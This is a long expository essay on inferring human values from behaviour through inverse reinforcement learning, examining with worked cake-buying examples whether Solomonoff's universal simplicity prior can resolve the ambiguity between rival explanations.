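# Solomonoff's simplicity prior and the inference of human values from behaviour

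## What behaviour leaves open about a person's wants

Inferring human values from behaviour means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists and computer scientists began working on this problem separately, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that they arrived at much the same mathematics. Both fields also face the difficulty that any stretch of behaviour fits many different wants. One proposed way to choose among them is the universal prior of the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff, a formal version of Occam's razor in which each extra bit in the program that describes a hypothesis halves the hypothesis's weight. Researchers disagree about whether this prior would pick out the person's actual wants.

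### The basic terms

A woman walks home past a bakery every evening. The bakery is open five evenings a week, and on each of them she buys a slice of cake. Each time, she says she wishes she did not.

Her *environment* consists of the states her situation can be in (bakery open, bakery shut), the actions available to her (buy, walk past), and the way each action changes the state. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each state and action a number for how much she wants it. A *policy* specifies what she would do in every situation, including situations that never come up. The *planner* is the process, including all its errors and biases, that turns her reward function into her policy.

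The notation comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). An environment consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting state, and a function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each pair (s, a). A policy π assigns an action to each state. A planner p takes a whole reward function and returns a policy, so p(R) = π means that someone with wants R and way of deciding p would behave exactly as π describes. A planner and a reward function together form a *planner-reward pair*, which is *compatible* with a policy if it produces exactly that policy. Policies here are deterministic, but they can still depend on any detail of a person's day that affects a decision, because a state can include the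 whole history so far.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program finds, by trial and error, a policy that collects as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the abstract, they call the main difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that the same observed policy can be optimal for a large set of reward functions.

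One more quantity measures how much a wrong guess costs. Write V(π, R) for the total reward that a person can expect from following policy π when R describes the person's wants. (Many versions count later rewards for less, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by βᵗ, for some β between 0 and 1.) The *regret* of π is the reward lost by following it instead of the best policy:

regret(π, R) = max over all π′ of V(π′, R) − V(π, R)

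Suppose that a slice of cake is worth 6 to the woman and that walking past is worth 10, because of what it does for her health. Each purchase then costs her 4, and her regret over a week, without discounting, is 20. Suppose instead that cake is worth 6 and walking past is worth nothing. The regret of the very same policy is now 0. (Dividing these numbers by 10 would bring them within Armstrong and Mindermann's range and change nothing of substance.)

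### Bayes' rule and bits of evidence

An observer who starts from behaviour needs a rule for weighing explanations against it, and the standard one is Bayes' rule. Before looking, the observer gives each hypothesis H a probability P(H), the *prior*. The *likelihood*, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence E if H is true. The *posterior* is the probability of H after the observer has taken the evidence into account:

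P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) reduces the many forms of the rule to a product of prior probability and predictive power. When two rival hypotheses are compared, the probability of the evidence, P(E), cancels, so the odds between them after the evidence equal the odds before it times the ratio of their likelihoods. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the multiplication into addition. Arbital's online tutorial *Bayes' rule* counts a factor of 2 in the likelihood ratio as one *bit* of evidence.

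The observer compares two hypotheses about the woman. The first is that she loves cake and will buy it on 80% of the evenings when the bakery is open. The second is that she cares more about her health, has ordinary self-control, and will buy it on 20% of them. The observer thinks that people of the second sort are four times as common, so the first hypothesis starts at odds of 1 to 4, or −2 bits. Each purchase is four times as likely if she loves cake, which adds 2 bits. The two evenings when the bakery is shut add nothing, since she walks past on either hypothesis. After one week and five purchases, the total is −2 + 10 = 8 bits, or odds of 256 to 1 that she loves cake.

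These observations cannot, however, separate the cake-lover hypothesis from a third hypothesis, on which she cares more about her health but has poor self-control, and so also buys cake on 80% of open evenings. Each purchase is equally likely under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1 and the purchase provides zero bits of evidence between them. After a year of evenings, the odds between the two hypotheses are still the observer's prior odds.

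### Four readings of the same evenings

Other explanations are possible. Here are four, with the rewards each assigns on an evening when the bakery is open.

| Reading | Buying cake | Walking past | How she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants cake | 6 | 0 | Picks the best option |
| She wants health and is weak-willed | 6 | 10, a little later | Gives too much weight to whatever is near |
| She wants to do exactly what she does | 1 | 0 | Picks the best option |
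| She hates cake | −6 | 0 | Always picks the worst option |

On all four readings, she buys cake every evening the shop is open. Her remark afterwards would be evidence against the idea that she loves cake and never talks like that, but speech is behaviour too, and each reading can be extended to cover it. If she wants cake, she may also want to say what people tend to say about cake. If she is weak-willed, she means the remark. On the third reading, she wants to say it because she says it, and on the fourth, she says it because it is the last thing she wants to say.

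Weakness of will can be modelled precisely. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) wrote weak-willed planners as short programs that multiply a reward d steps ahead by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. For example, a woman walking home from work passes a shop where she can buy a cake worth 6 to her, or skip it and gain a health benefit worth 10 one step later. With k = 1, the cake counts for its full 6 at the counter and the benefit for 10/2 = 5, so she buys the cake. Ten steps earlier, as she leaves work, the cake counts for 6/11, about 0.55, and the benefit for 10/12, about 0.83, so she fully intends to walk past.

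The third reading is purely mechanical. Armstrong and Mindermann assign a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy selects in each state, and 0 to every other action. Rawat and Rust give a version for policies that involve chance, in which the reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. They call this version the trivial estimator, and it fits any behaviour perfectly.

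In a separate essay, Armstrong lists several explanations compatible with the same behaviour, including a "fully anti-rational" planner, which chooses the worst option instead of the best. If every reward is also reversed, the two reversals cancel and the behaviour stays the same.

If people who know the woman would accept the second reading as a fair account of her wants and mistakes, it is the *intended pair*. The third is a *degenerate pair*, which is built from the policy and gives no information about what she wants. The fourth is a *sign-flipped pair*.

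### Scale, unseen situations and unknown irrationality

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every number in one row of the table leaves the woman's preferences and choices unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward usually changes nothing either. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, qualifies both claims. If she chooses with some randomness, doubling the rewards implies that she chooses more decisively, unless the observer also doubles the assumed noise. Adding a constant bonus per evening has no effect only if her choices cannot change the number of evenings.

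A second kind of ambiguity concerns rewards that agree on everything the observer has seen and come apart elsewhere. Suppose the woman reaches the bakery's street by turning left at a corner. Add 3 to the reward for turning left and subtract 3 from the reward for leaving that street. Discounting aside, the two changes cancel by the time she gets home, so none of her choices change. Now let the council reroute the road, so that a left turn leads somewhere else. The altered reward function still pays 3 for turning left, and the deduction never comes. In general, for any function h that assigns a number to each state, the reward functions

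R(s, a) and R(s, a) + β × (expected value of h at the next state) − h(s)

produce the same behaviour in the original environment, and may produce different behaviour in a new one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the matching limit: in the standard model of a slightly noisy chooser, behaviour in a known environment fixes the reward function only up to such an h.

Incomplete observation makes a person's wants even harder to determine. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) addresses reward functions that fit all the demonstrations but also make actions that nobody took look optimal. Its method penalises such functions, then chooses the reward function that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a policy assumed to be much worse. This yields an answer, but the answer depends partly on the researcher's choices.

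More observation can remove much of this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments determines their rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that the observer knows how the person's wants turn into actions.

With people, nobody knows that, so the third ambiguity is the serious one. Even if the observer knew the woman's entire policy, covering every street and every bakery she could ever walk past, each of the four readings would have a version that fits all of it. Armstrong points out that there would then be nothing left to observe, because the observer could already predict everything she will do. Yet the readings imply very different kinds of help. A helper who wrongly concludes that she wants cake, and keeps buying it for her, leaves her with the regret of 20 a week. A helper who wrongly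 concludes that she hates it, and keeps her out of the bakery, leaves a true cake lover 30 worse off.

Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming a planner, usually one that picks the best option apart from some random noise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption a big limitation. Its example is someone who is still finding out which films they like, so their early choices are poor evidence of their taste. If an observer can assume only that such a learner's average regret shrinks towards zero, the observer can find out which choice is best for the learner, but no method guarantees good estimates of the rewards themselves.

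An example from Evans and colleagues shows how much the inferred preference depends on the assumed planner. A simulated person chooses a donut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. From the same choices, a model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts, while their own model, which allows for temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. Human judges reason in a similar way. After seeing the person head for the cafe twice, 120 participants rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of a stop for donuts. But the model could infer a preference for the cafe only because its designers had decided in advance which kinds of error were possible, and they had not included always choosing the worst option.

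### Why not just copy her?

Predicting or imitating the woman's behaviour would be easier than inferring her wants, and for many purposes it is enough. One reason to infer her wants anyway is that they can help predict what she would do if circumstances changed. Denmark's tax on new cars, for example, has long been among the highest in the world and has hardly varied, so past purchases alone are little help in predicting the effects of a lower tax. In a study described by Rawat and Rust, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what Danish drivers want and used those estimates to work out the effects. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut emissions.

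Rawat and Rust's survey also describes an experiment in which Fu and colleagues (2018) disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant." An ant trained by imitation failed completely, but one with a reward function learned in a form that carries over to new conditions developed a new way of crawling. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task."

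The other reason is that people make mistakes, and a perfect copy repeats them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes an "easy goal inference problem", which is to find any reasonable account of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do in every circumstance. He considers the problem wide open. A helper that copied the woman accurately would buy cake on five evenings a week. To serve her better than she serves herself, it would have to know which parts of her behaviour are errors, so Christiano calls the model of error "the main affair."

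Christiano grants that a simple model of error can be good enough in a narrow domain, and results from route planning support this. Rawat and Rust report that Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Christiano thinks such a model is not good enough for designing a city or running a company, because nobody has a simple and roughly correct account of the mistakes people make in those domains.

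Further observation cannot remove the ambiguity that matters most to anyone who wants to help. It does not favour any of the four readings over the others, so the choice depends on the prior. The natural candidate is a prior that favours short explanations, since people ordinarily choose this way between theories that fit the same facts. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, so the shortest explanation of the woman's evenings may not get her wants right.

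## 1964 to the 2010s: Solomonoff's prior as a formal Occam's razor

Solomonoff designed his prior to predict sequences of symbols, not to infer what people want. While studying physics at the University of Chicago in the late 1940s, he discussed induction with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to work out, by logic alone, how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Solomonoff adopted this aim but looked to computing for the answer. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he proposed that the prior probability of a sequence should depend on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print it. He warned in the abstract that the paper contained few rigorous results. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin supplied a precise framework around 1970, and Solomonoff proved the main theorem in 1978.

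### Building the prior from coin flips

A *universal machine* is a computer that can imitate every other computer, given a suitable interpreter. The version in Solomonoff's theory reads bits from an input tape, one at a time and in one direction, and writes bits that it cannot erase to an output tape. Its programming language is called the *reference language*.

Now let coin flips supply the input. Any particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), because each of its bits has to match a flip and each match has a probability of one half. The prior probability of a finite string x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine then prints something beginning with x. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, gives the formula:

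M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

Each program in the sum stops at the bit that completes x, so no program in the sum is the beginning of another. Such programs are *self-delimiting*, since they need no extra mark to show where they end. A program of length ℓ takes up a share 2^(−ℓ) of all the possible runs of coin flips, and these shares do not overlap, so the total cannot exceed 1. If every longer input with the same beginning also counted, the sum would grow without limit.

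The *description length* of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x and stops. It is also called Kolmogorov complexity, and Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the same measure independently in the 1960s. Short programs make the largest contributions to M(x), so a string with a short description has a high prior probability.

The same weighting works for hypotheses. Call a program that gives a probability to each next symbol a *source*. If every source ν gets the weight 2^(−K(ν)), then averaging their predictions gives

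M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x), summed over all sources ν

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, treat the two formulas as equivalent, although their values are not exactly equal. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, see this prior as reconciling Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations with William of Ockham's advice to keep only the simplest. Solomonoff keeps all the theories that fit and gives the simpler ones more weight.

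### Three evenings on a toy machine

A toy machine shows the arithmetic. It reads two bits, which tell it what to print.

| First two bits | Output |
|---|---|
| 00 | 0 for ever |
| 01 | 1 for ever |
| 10 | 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on |
| 11 | A copy of whatever bits follow |

Write 1 for each open evening on which the woman buys cake and 0 for each on which she walks past. After three purchases the string is 111. Two programs print it: 01, which has two bits, and 11 followed by 111, which has five. So

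M(111) = 1/4 + 1/32 = 9/32

If she buys cake on the fourth evening too, the string becomes 1111, and M(1111) = 1/4 + 1/64 = 17/64. If she walks past, it becomes 1110. Only the copying program can print that, so M(1110) = 1/64. The probability that she buys is M(1111) divided by M(111), which is 17/18, or about 94%. The same calculation gives 50% after one purchase, when steady buying and strict alternation still have equal weight, and 90% after two.

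This machine has only four kinds of program, so it is not universal. A universal machine would also have programs for "buys except on her birthday" and for every other pattern a computer can produce, each with its own small weight.

### Changing the reference language

The designer had to decide what the two bits stand for. If 01 had instead printed three 1s and then 0s for ever, with the other instructions unchanged, M(111) would still be 9/32, but M(1110) would be 17/64 and M(1111) would be 1/64. After the same three purchases, the probability that she buys on the fourth evening would then be 1/18.

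Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, uses Python to show how a program's length depends on the language. A program that prints 0 for ever takes two lines, while one that prints ten 0s and then 1s for ever takes several more. In a language where switching from 0s to 1s after ten digits is a basic operation, the second program is shorter. Neth calls such languages "gruesome", after a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined "grue" as green if already observed and blue otherwise, so every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. Whether "all emeralds are green" is a simpler theory than "all emeralds are grue" depends on which of the two words the language treats as basic.

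The *invariance theorem* limits the damage. Let U and V be two universal machines. Anyone who has a program for V can run it on U by putting an interpreter for V in front of it. If the interpreter is c bits long, then for every string x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The same holds in the other direction with another interpreter, so the two description lengths never differ by more than a fixed number of bits, however long or complicated x is.

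The weakness is that c has no upper limit. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg points out in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that its effect depends on whether the machines or the string is chosen first. If two machines are fixed and the string then grows, the difference per symbol shrinks to zero, but if the string is fixed first, the machines can be chosen to make the difference arbitrarily large. Anyone comparing explanations of one person's behaviour is in the second situation. A difference of a thousand bits, which is not much code, changes the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of 2^1000.

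Solomonoff long regarded this dependence as "a serious flaw in the concept" and looked for a machine free of arbitrariness. Late in life he gave up the search and came to treat the choice of machine as a way to include prior knowledge. In 2010, Markus Müller made the most systematic attempt to find a natural machine. He asked how probable it is that one universal machine imitates another, given the lengths of the interpreters, and looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged, but no such distribution exists. Leike and Hutter observe that insisting on a machine for which a standard machine has a short interpreter only moves the question to the choice of the standard machine.

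### Why the predictions converge

For prediction, the choice of language matters less and less as data accumulate. Suppose that a computable source μ generates the sequence. Write M(1 | past) and μ(1 | past) for the probabilities that M and μ give to the next symbol being 1, given everything so far. Then

Σ E[(M(1 | past) − μ(1 | past))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

The sum runs over all time steps, and E is the average over the sequences that μ might generate. The factor ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35.

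Suppose the woman buys cake at random on 80% of open evenings, and the shortest program for this source has 20 bits. The total on the left is then at most about 6.93. Each forecast that is off by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of evenings with an error at least that large is at most 693, or a little under three years of open evenings. The actual number may be far smaller.

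The proof rests on the fact that M already contains μ. Since μ is one of the sources in the mixture, with weight 2^(−K(μ)), and the other sources can only add to the total,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x) for every string x

This property is *dominance*. A forecast's *log loss* is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. The log losses along a sequence add up to −log₂ of the probability of the whole sequence, so taking logarithms of the inequality shows that M's total loss exceeds μ's by at most K(μ) bits on any sequence. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, states Solomonoff's theorem in this log-loss form and notes that it also holds for squared error. The squared-error form follows from Pinsker's inequality, by which the expected extra log loss at each step is at least 2/ln 2 times the squared difference between M's and μ's probabilities. The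 expected squared differences therefore have a finite total over an infinite sequence, so they must shrink towards zero.

The toy machine illustrates the bound. If the woman buys every evening, the forecasts for the first four purchases are 5/8, 1/2, 9/10 and 17/18, with log losses of about 0.68, 1, 0.15 and 0.08 bits. As she keeps buying, the total loss approaches 2 bits, the length of the program 01, but never exceeds it.

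A different reference language adds at most a constant to K(μ), so it can raise the bound on total prediction error but keeps it finite. This is why, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), prediction succeeds in the long run "even for terrible choices" of machine. Success may take a long time, though. For a sequence with no randomness, the number of wrong predictions is at most the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Leike and Hutter note that if this program is longer than m bits, the bound does not rule out an error at each of the first m steps. If the woman's habit takes 2,000 bits to describe in the chosen language, the bound allows nearly eight years of wrong forecasts.

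### Explanations that predict the same thing

The convergence theorem concerns the mixture's forecasts. When several sources make the same forecasts, it does not imply that the weight settles on the right one. Observations leave the odds between such sources at their prior values, as they did for the cake lover and the woman with poor self-control. Under the universal prior, if one source's description is k bits shorter than another's, the odds in its favour remain 2^k to 1 however many observations are made.

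Suppose the description of the cake lover is 3 bits shorter than the alternative in one reference language and 7 bits longer in another. An observer who uses the first language will always hold, at 8 to 1, that she loves cake, and an observer who uses the second will always hold the opposite, at 128 to 1. Their forecasts of her evenings will still converge.

This was not a defect for Solomonoff's own purposes. He liked Carnap's approach because it went directly from data to probabilities "without explicitly considering various theories or 'explanations' of the data". Rathmanner and Hutter likewise write that, from a practical standpoint, "only the predictions and not the models themselves are of importance." But someone who wants to know what a person values is trying to learn about the models themselves. The theory's best theorem therefore doesn't support using the prior to infer values.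 That use needs some other reason to think that the shorter of two explanations with identical predictions is the true one.

### When an agent acts on a bad prior

Prior odds that evidence cannot change may also determine how an agent acts. In 2000, Hutter proposed AIXI, an idealised agent that places a universal prior over all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter showed that AIXI was optimal in several senses, but he and Leike later showed that these results were trivial or depended on the reference language.

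Their main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. They start with any computable policy, such as never leaving the house, and rewards between 0 and 1. They define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent stays indoors, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it goes out. They then choose a reference language in which this environment has a very short program, so that it outweighs everything else. As long as staying in offers an expected reward above some small threshold ε, going out is never worth the risk. The agent also gets no evidence against this environment, because it and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions about life indoors.

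The language that produces this need not be remote from an ordinary one. By Leike and Hutter's bound, an interpreter of −log₂ ε bits, rounded up, is enough to run the ordinary language on the bad one. For ε = 0.001 that is ten bits. In prediction, ten extra bits would raise the ceiling on total squared error by about 3.5. Here they can fix an agent's behaviour permanently. An agent that earns a reward for each symbol it predicts correctly can get stuck with a policy that is right one time in three, which is worse than tossing a coin. (An agent that cares only about its very next reward escapes, since no threat about the future can affect it.)

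They also built an *indifference prior* for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. Every program in the prior's language begins with m bits that scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all possible scramblings, the agent's actions make no difference to what it expects to see, so every policy counts as optimal.

Leike and Hutter call both languages unnatural, and few people would disagree, but the theory supplies no standard for judging which languages are natural. Their results concern an agent choosing its own actions, not an observer judging what someone else wants. In both cases, though, the disputed hypotheses agree on everything that anyone will observe, so a small change in the language can permanently settle which one is favoured.

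### Approaching M without computing it

Even with the language settled, nobody can compute M(x), but it can be approximated from below. An algorithm can run the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, and so on, adding 2^(−ℓ) to a running total whenever a program of ℓ bits completes x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x), but nobody can tell at any stage how far it still has to go. A program that has run for a billion steps may print the next bit soon or never, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can decide such questions. Hutter (2005) calls M "enumerable" but not "estimable" in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*.

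The predictions are harder to approximate than M itself. Each one is a ratio, such as M(1111)/M(111), and since the estimates of both parts keep rising, the estimate of the ratio can go up or down. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no procedure can approach the predictions from below. If one could, a computer could run it while writing 1s until it showed that the predicted probability of another 1 was above one half, then write a 0, and repeat these steps forever. The resulting sequence is computable, so the predictions must converge on it. But they favour the wrong symbol at every 0, and there are infinitely many 0s, so no such procedure can exist.

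Hilary Putnam had used a similar argument against Carnap in 1963. For any forecaster that a computer can run, one can build a sequence by writing, at each step, a symbol to which the forecaster gives a probability of at most 50%. The sequence is computable, but the forecaster never learns it. For the toy machine, the sequence can be 0, 1 and then 0 for ever, meaning that the woman walks past once, buys once and never buys again. From the third evening on, the forecast stays at 50%. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* adds that computable predictors that can learn a very wide range of sequences must themselves be complex.

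Solomonoff was not troubled by this. In a 2009 abstract, Solomonoff, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, maintained that the incomputability of his method "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". He regarded the ideal as a gold standard that usable methods could approximate, for instance by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time. (Some later priors count a program's running time as well as its length.)

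Neth argues that advocates' reply to the complaint that Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable undermines their reply to the complaint that its choice of language is arbitrary. They answer the first by recommending computable approximations and the second by pointing out that all Solomonoff priors converge. But by Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different ones. The convergence proof requires that neither prior rule out anything the other allows. When that condition fails, two observers with the same evidence can disagree for ever, and may even move towards maximal disagreement. One could admit only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but then all of them would share an assumption about the world that Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid.

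Neth's argument is sound for approximations in general, but it does not show that any two approximations people would actually use will diverge. The dilemma hardly arises when inferring what people want. Even the exact priors do not converge on questions where the hypotheses predict the same behaviour, so using an approximation does not sacrifice convergence there.

### Does the theory justify Occam's razor or assume it?

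If the theory showed that simple explanations are more probably true, that would be a reason to prefer them even where data cannot decide. Some advocates come close to claiming this. Rathmanner and Hutter write that, through Solomonoff, one can argue that the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference "is solved". The computer scientist Vitányi is more cautious in *A General System for Machine Learning*, crediting Solomonoff with partially resolving the old problem of where a valid prior comes from, because one universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions.

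Sterkenburg reconstructed the argument in 2016. Its first premise is that Solomonoff's predictors favour simplicity, in the sense of short programs. The second is that these predictors are reliable whenever a computable source generates the data, by the convergence theorem. The conclusion is that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth in essentially every case.

Sterkenburg's objection starts from a result that Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved in 2013. It concerns mixtures of all the sources whose probabilities a computer can approach from below, where every source has positive weight and a computer can approach the weights in the same way. Every such mixture is identical to Solomonoff's M for some universal machine, and every M is such a mixture. A prior that puts 99% of its weight on one convoluted source and spreads the rest over all the others is therefore also a Solomonoff prior.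 It also converges, because the proof of the convergence theorem uses only the fact that the true source has some weight. In his view, the assumption that the source is computable explains the convergence, and the theorem shows only that a predictor that makes this assumption succeeds when the assumption is true.

Any way of spreading a total weight of 1 over all programs must favour simplicity to some extent. There are infinitely many programs but only finitely many below any given length, so the combined weight of all programs longer than a given length must approach zero as that length increases. However, this doesn't determine how to rank any finite set of hypotheses, such as the rival accounts of one woman's evenings.

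A stronger defence drops the assumption that the world is computable. By the dominance argument, M's total log loss on any sequence exceeds that of any given computable forecaster by no more than a constant. So if any computable method succeeds, M does too. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's attempt to vindicate induction as a method that works if any method does. But he objects that M's predictions are not computable, so nobody could use M, and every usable approximation loses the guarantee.

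His 2026 chapter also criticises the idea that Solomonoff's method is a gold standard. For any computable prediction method, however poor, someone could devise a universal machine and a time limit that would make it count as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal. The advice to approximate the ideal then amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether that advice needed so much mathematics.

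Sterkenburg applies the same criticism to recent work on neural networks. Mingard and colleagues (2025) set the parameters of small networks at random and looked at which functions resulted. A function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit in its description, as measured by a common compression method, and they suggested that this built-in preference for simple functions helps to explain why such networks generalise well. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting, but he thinks that linking it to Solomonoff adds nothing. In his view, the networks have one particular bias, and it would be more useful to ask which kinds of data that bias suits. If he is right, anyone who uses description length to judge which goals might explain a person's behaviour also needs a reason to think that this measure suits the subject.

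Sterkenburg still defends Occam's razor, but with a different argument, from statistical learning theory. In a passage quoted in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), he defends this argument as "an honest epistemic justification" that does not assume the truth to be simple. A learner who chooses from a simpler class of hypotheses has a better guarantee that success on past data will carry over to new data. That is a good reason to prefer simplicity as a means to prediction. But two accounts of the woman that agree about every evening, past and future, will do equally well on new data, so the guarantee gives no reason to choose one over the other.

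## 2000 to 2015: a simplicity prior over the goals of a rational person

An observer who already knows the planner has to infer only the reward function. Until about 2015, most researchers worked on this easier version of the problem. Many reward functions still fit any given behaviour, so the observer needs a way to choose among them.

### The reward functions that fit

In 2000, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. In their version, each state has its own reward. Write the rewards as a list R, with one number per state, and let P_π be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the person follows policy π. The total reward V that the person can expect from a state is that state's own reward plus the discounted total from wherever they go next:

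V = R + βP_π V, which gives V = (I − βP_π)^(−1) R

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. Now let P_a be the table for someone who takes action a in every state. The policy π is optimal if, in every state, its own action leads to a future at least as good as any other action would:

(P_π − P_a) V ≥ 0 for every action a

The reward function that is zero everywhere always meets this condition, because under it no action is better than any other and every policy is optimal. Any positive multiple of a reward function that meets the condition also meets it, and so does the sum of any two that do.

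For the woman outside the bakery, buying cake every evening the shop is open is optimal if her reward for buying is at least as large as her reward for walking past. Rewards of 6 and 0 meet this condition, as do 600 and 599, and 0 and 0.

To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell kept all rewards within a fixed range and looked for the reward function under which the observed actions beat the next-best ones by the widest margin. They also suggested subtracting a penalty for large rewards, on the grounds that a reward function with mostly small numbers is simpler. If b is her reward for buying, w is her reward for walking past, and both lie between −1 and 1, the quantity to maximise is

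(b − w) − λ(|b| + |w|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For any λ below 1, the answer is 1 for buying and −1 for walking past. For any λ above 1, it is 0 for both, so a strong enough preference for simplicity leaves her with no wants at all. Ng and Russell saw that their method could collapse in this way and recommended a penalty just below the point where it does.

The ambiguity in which a function h of the state alters the rewards but not the choices had come up a year earlier, in work on a different problem. Programmers often add extra rewards to help a learning program along, and this can go wrong. One simulated cyclist received a bonus for riding towards its goal and no penalty for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed how to add bonuses safely, a technique known as *reward shaping*. For any such h, the bonus for moving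 from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = βh(s′) − h(s)

Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[βh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + β[βh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + β²[βh(s₃) − h(s₂)] + … = −h(s₀)

Every term except the first, −h(s₀), cancels with another term. All policies that start from s₀ therefore lose the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. This assumes that h stays bounded and β is below 1, or that h is zero where the path ends. The three researchers also proved that a bonus of any other form will change the best policy in some environment.

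The woman's bonus of 3 was attached to turning left, so it failed when the council rerouted the road. If she instead gets 3 for reaching the bakery's street and loses 3 for leaving it, a left turn earns the bonus only when it leads there, and the bonus doesn't change her best choices on either the old map or the new one.

### What further observation can remove

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two kinds of ambiguity between reward functions. *Representational* ambiguity is harmless because the two functions differ only by a positive multiple or an added constant, and so rank policies identically in every environment. *Experimental* ambiguity matters because the functions lead to the same actions in the environments observed so far but would lead to different actions in some other one.

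New environments can remove experimental ambiguity, and an observer who can design them freely needs only a few. Suppose that walking past counts as 0 and cake as 1, which fixes the scale, and the observer wants to know the value of a currant bun between them. The observer offers the woman a choice between a bun for certain and a ticket with a 50% chance of cake. If she takes the bun, it is worth at least 0.5 to her, and the next ticket can have a 75% chance. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten offers determine the bun's value to within about a thousandth. Amin and Singh proved a general result of this kind, in which the number of experiments grows only logarithmically.

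But nobody can redesign a person's life at will, and the search above goes wrong if she makes a single careless choice. Amin and Singh also studied an observer who must choose from a fixed list of environments. They found that choosing the most informative one at each step is close to the best strategy, but much of the ambiguity may remain if the list is short.

Researchers still treat this as an open problem in practice. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term *feasible set* for all the reward functions that fit the evidence. Each new demonstration, comparison between two courses of action, or statement of how much one thing is worth relative to another rules some of them out. The usual remedies are to collect more evidence, which may not exist, or to make stronger assumptions, which may be false. According to Lazzati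 and Metelli, most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set and treat it as correct.

They propose preparing for the worst case instead. Let L(R, x) be the loss from choosing x if R is the person's reward function. Their method picks the x that minimises

max over all R in the feasible set of L(R, x)

How well this works depends on what the observer wants to do. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the woman always does what is best for her, and that she has bought cake every time. Someone who wants to choose for her on an ordinary evening can buy the cake and lose nothing, whichever feasible reward function is hers. Someone who wants to know how much she prefers cake to walking past can only narrow the answer to between 0 and 1, so the safest estimate is 0.5, which could be off by 0.5. If a fruit stall opens next to the bakery, her past choices give no information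 about fruit. Under the worst-case method, the observer then tosses a coin to choose between fruit and cake, with an expected loss of up to 0.5.

The feasible set also depends on the assumed planner. Suppose cake is worth 0.6 to her and walking past is worth 1. An observer who thinks she never makes mistakes rejects this reward function after one purchase, while an observer who allows for losses of 0.4 an evening keeps it.

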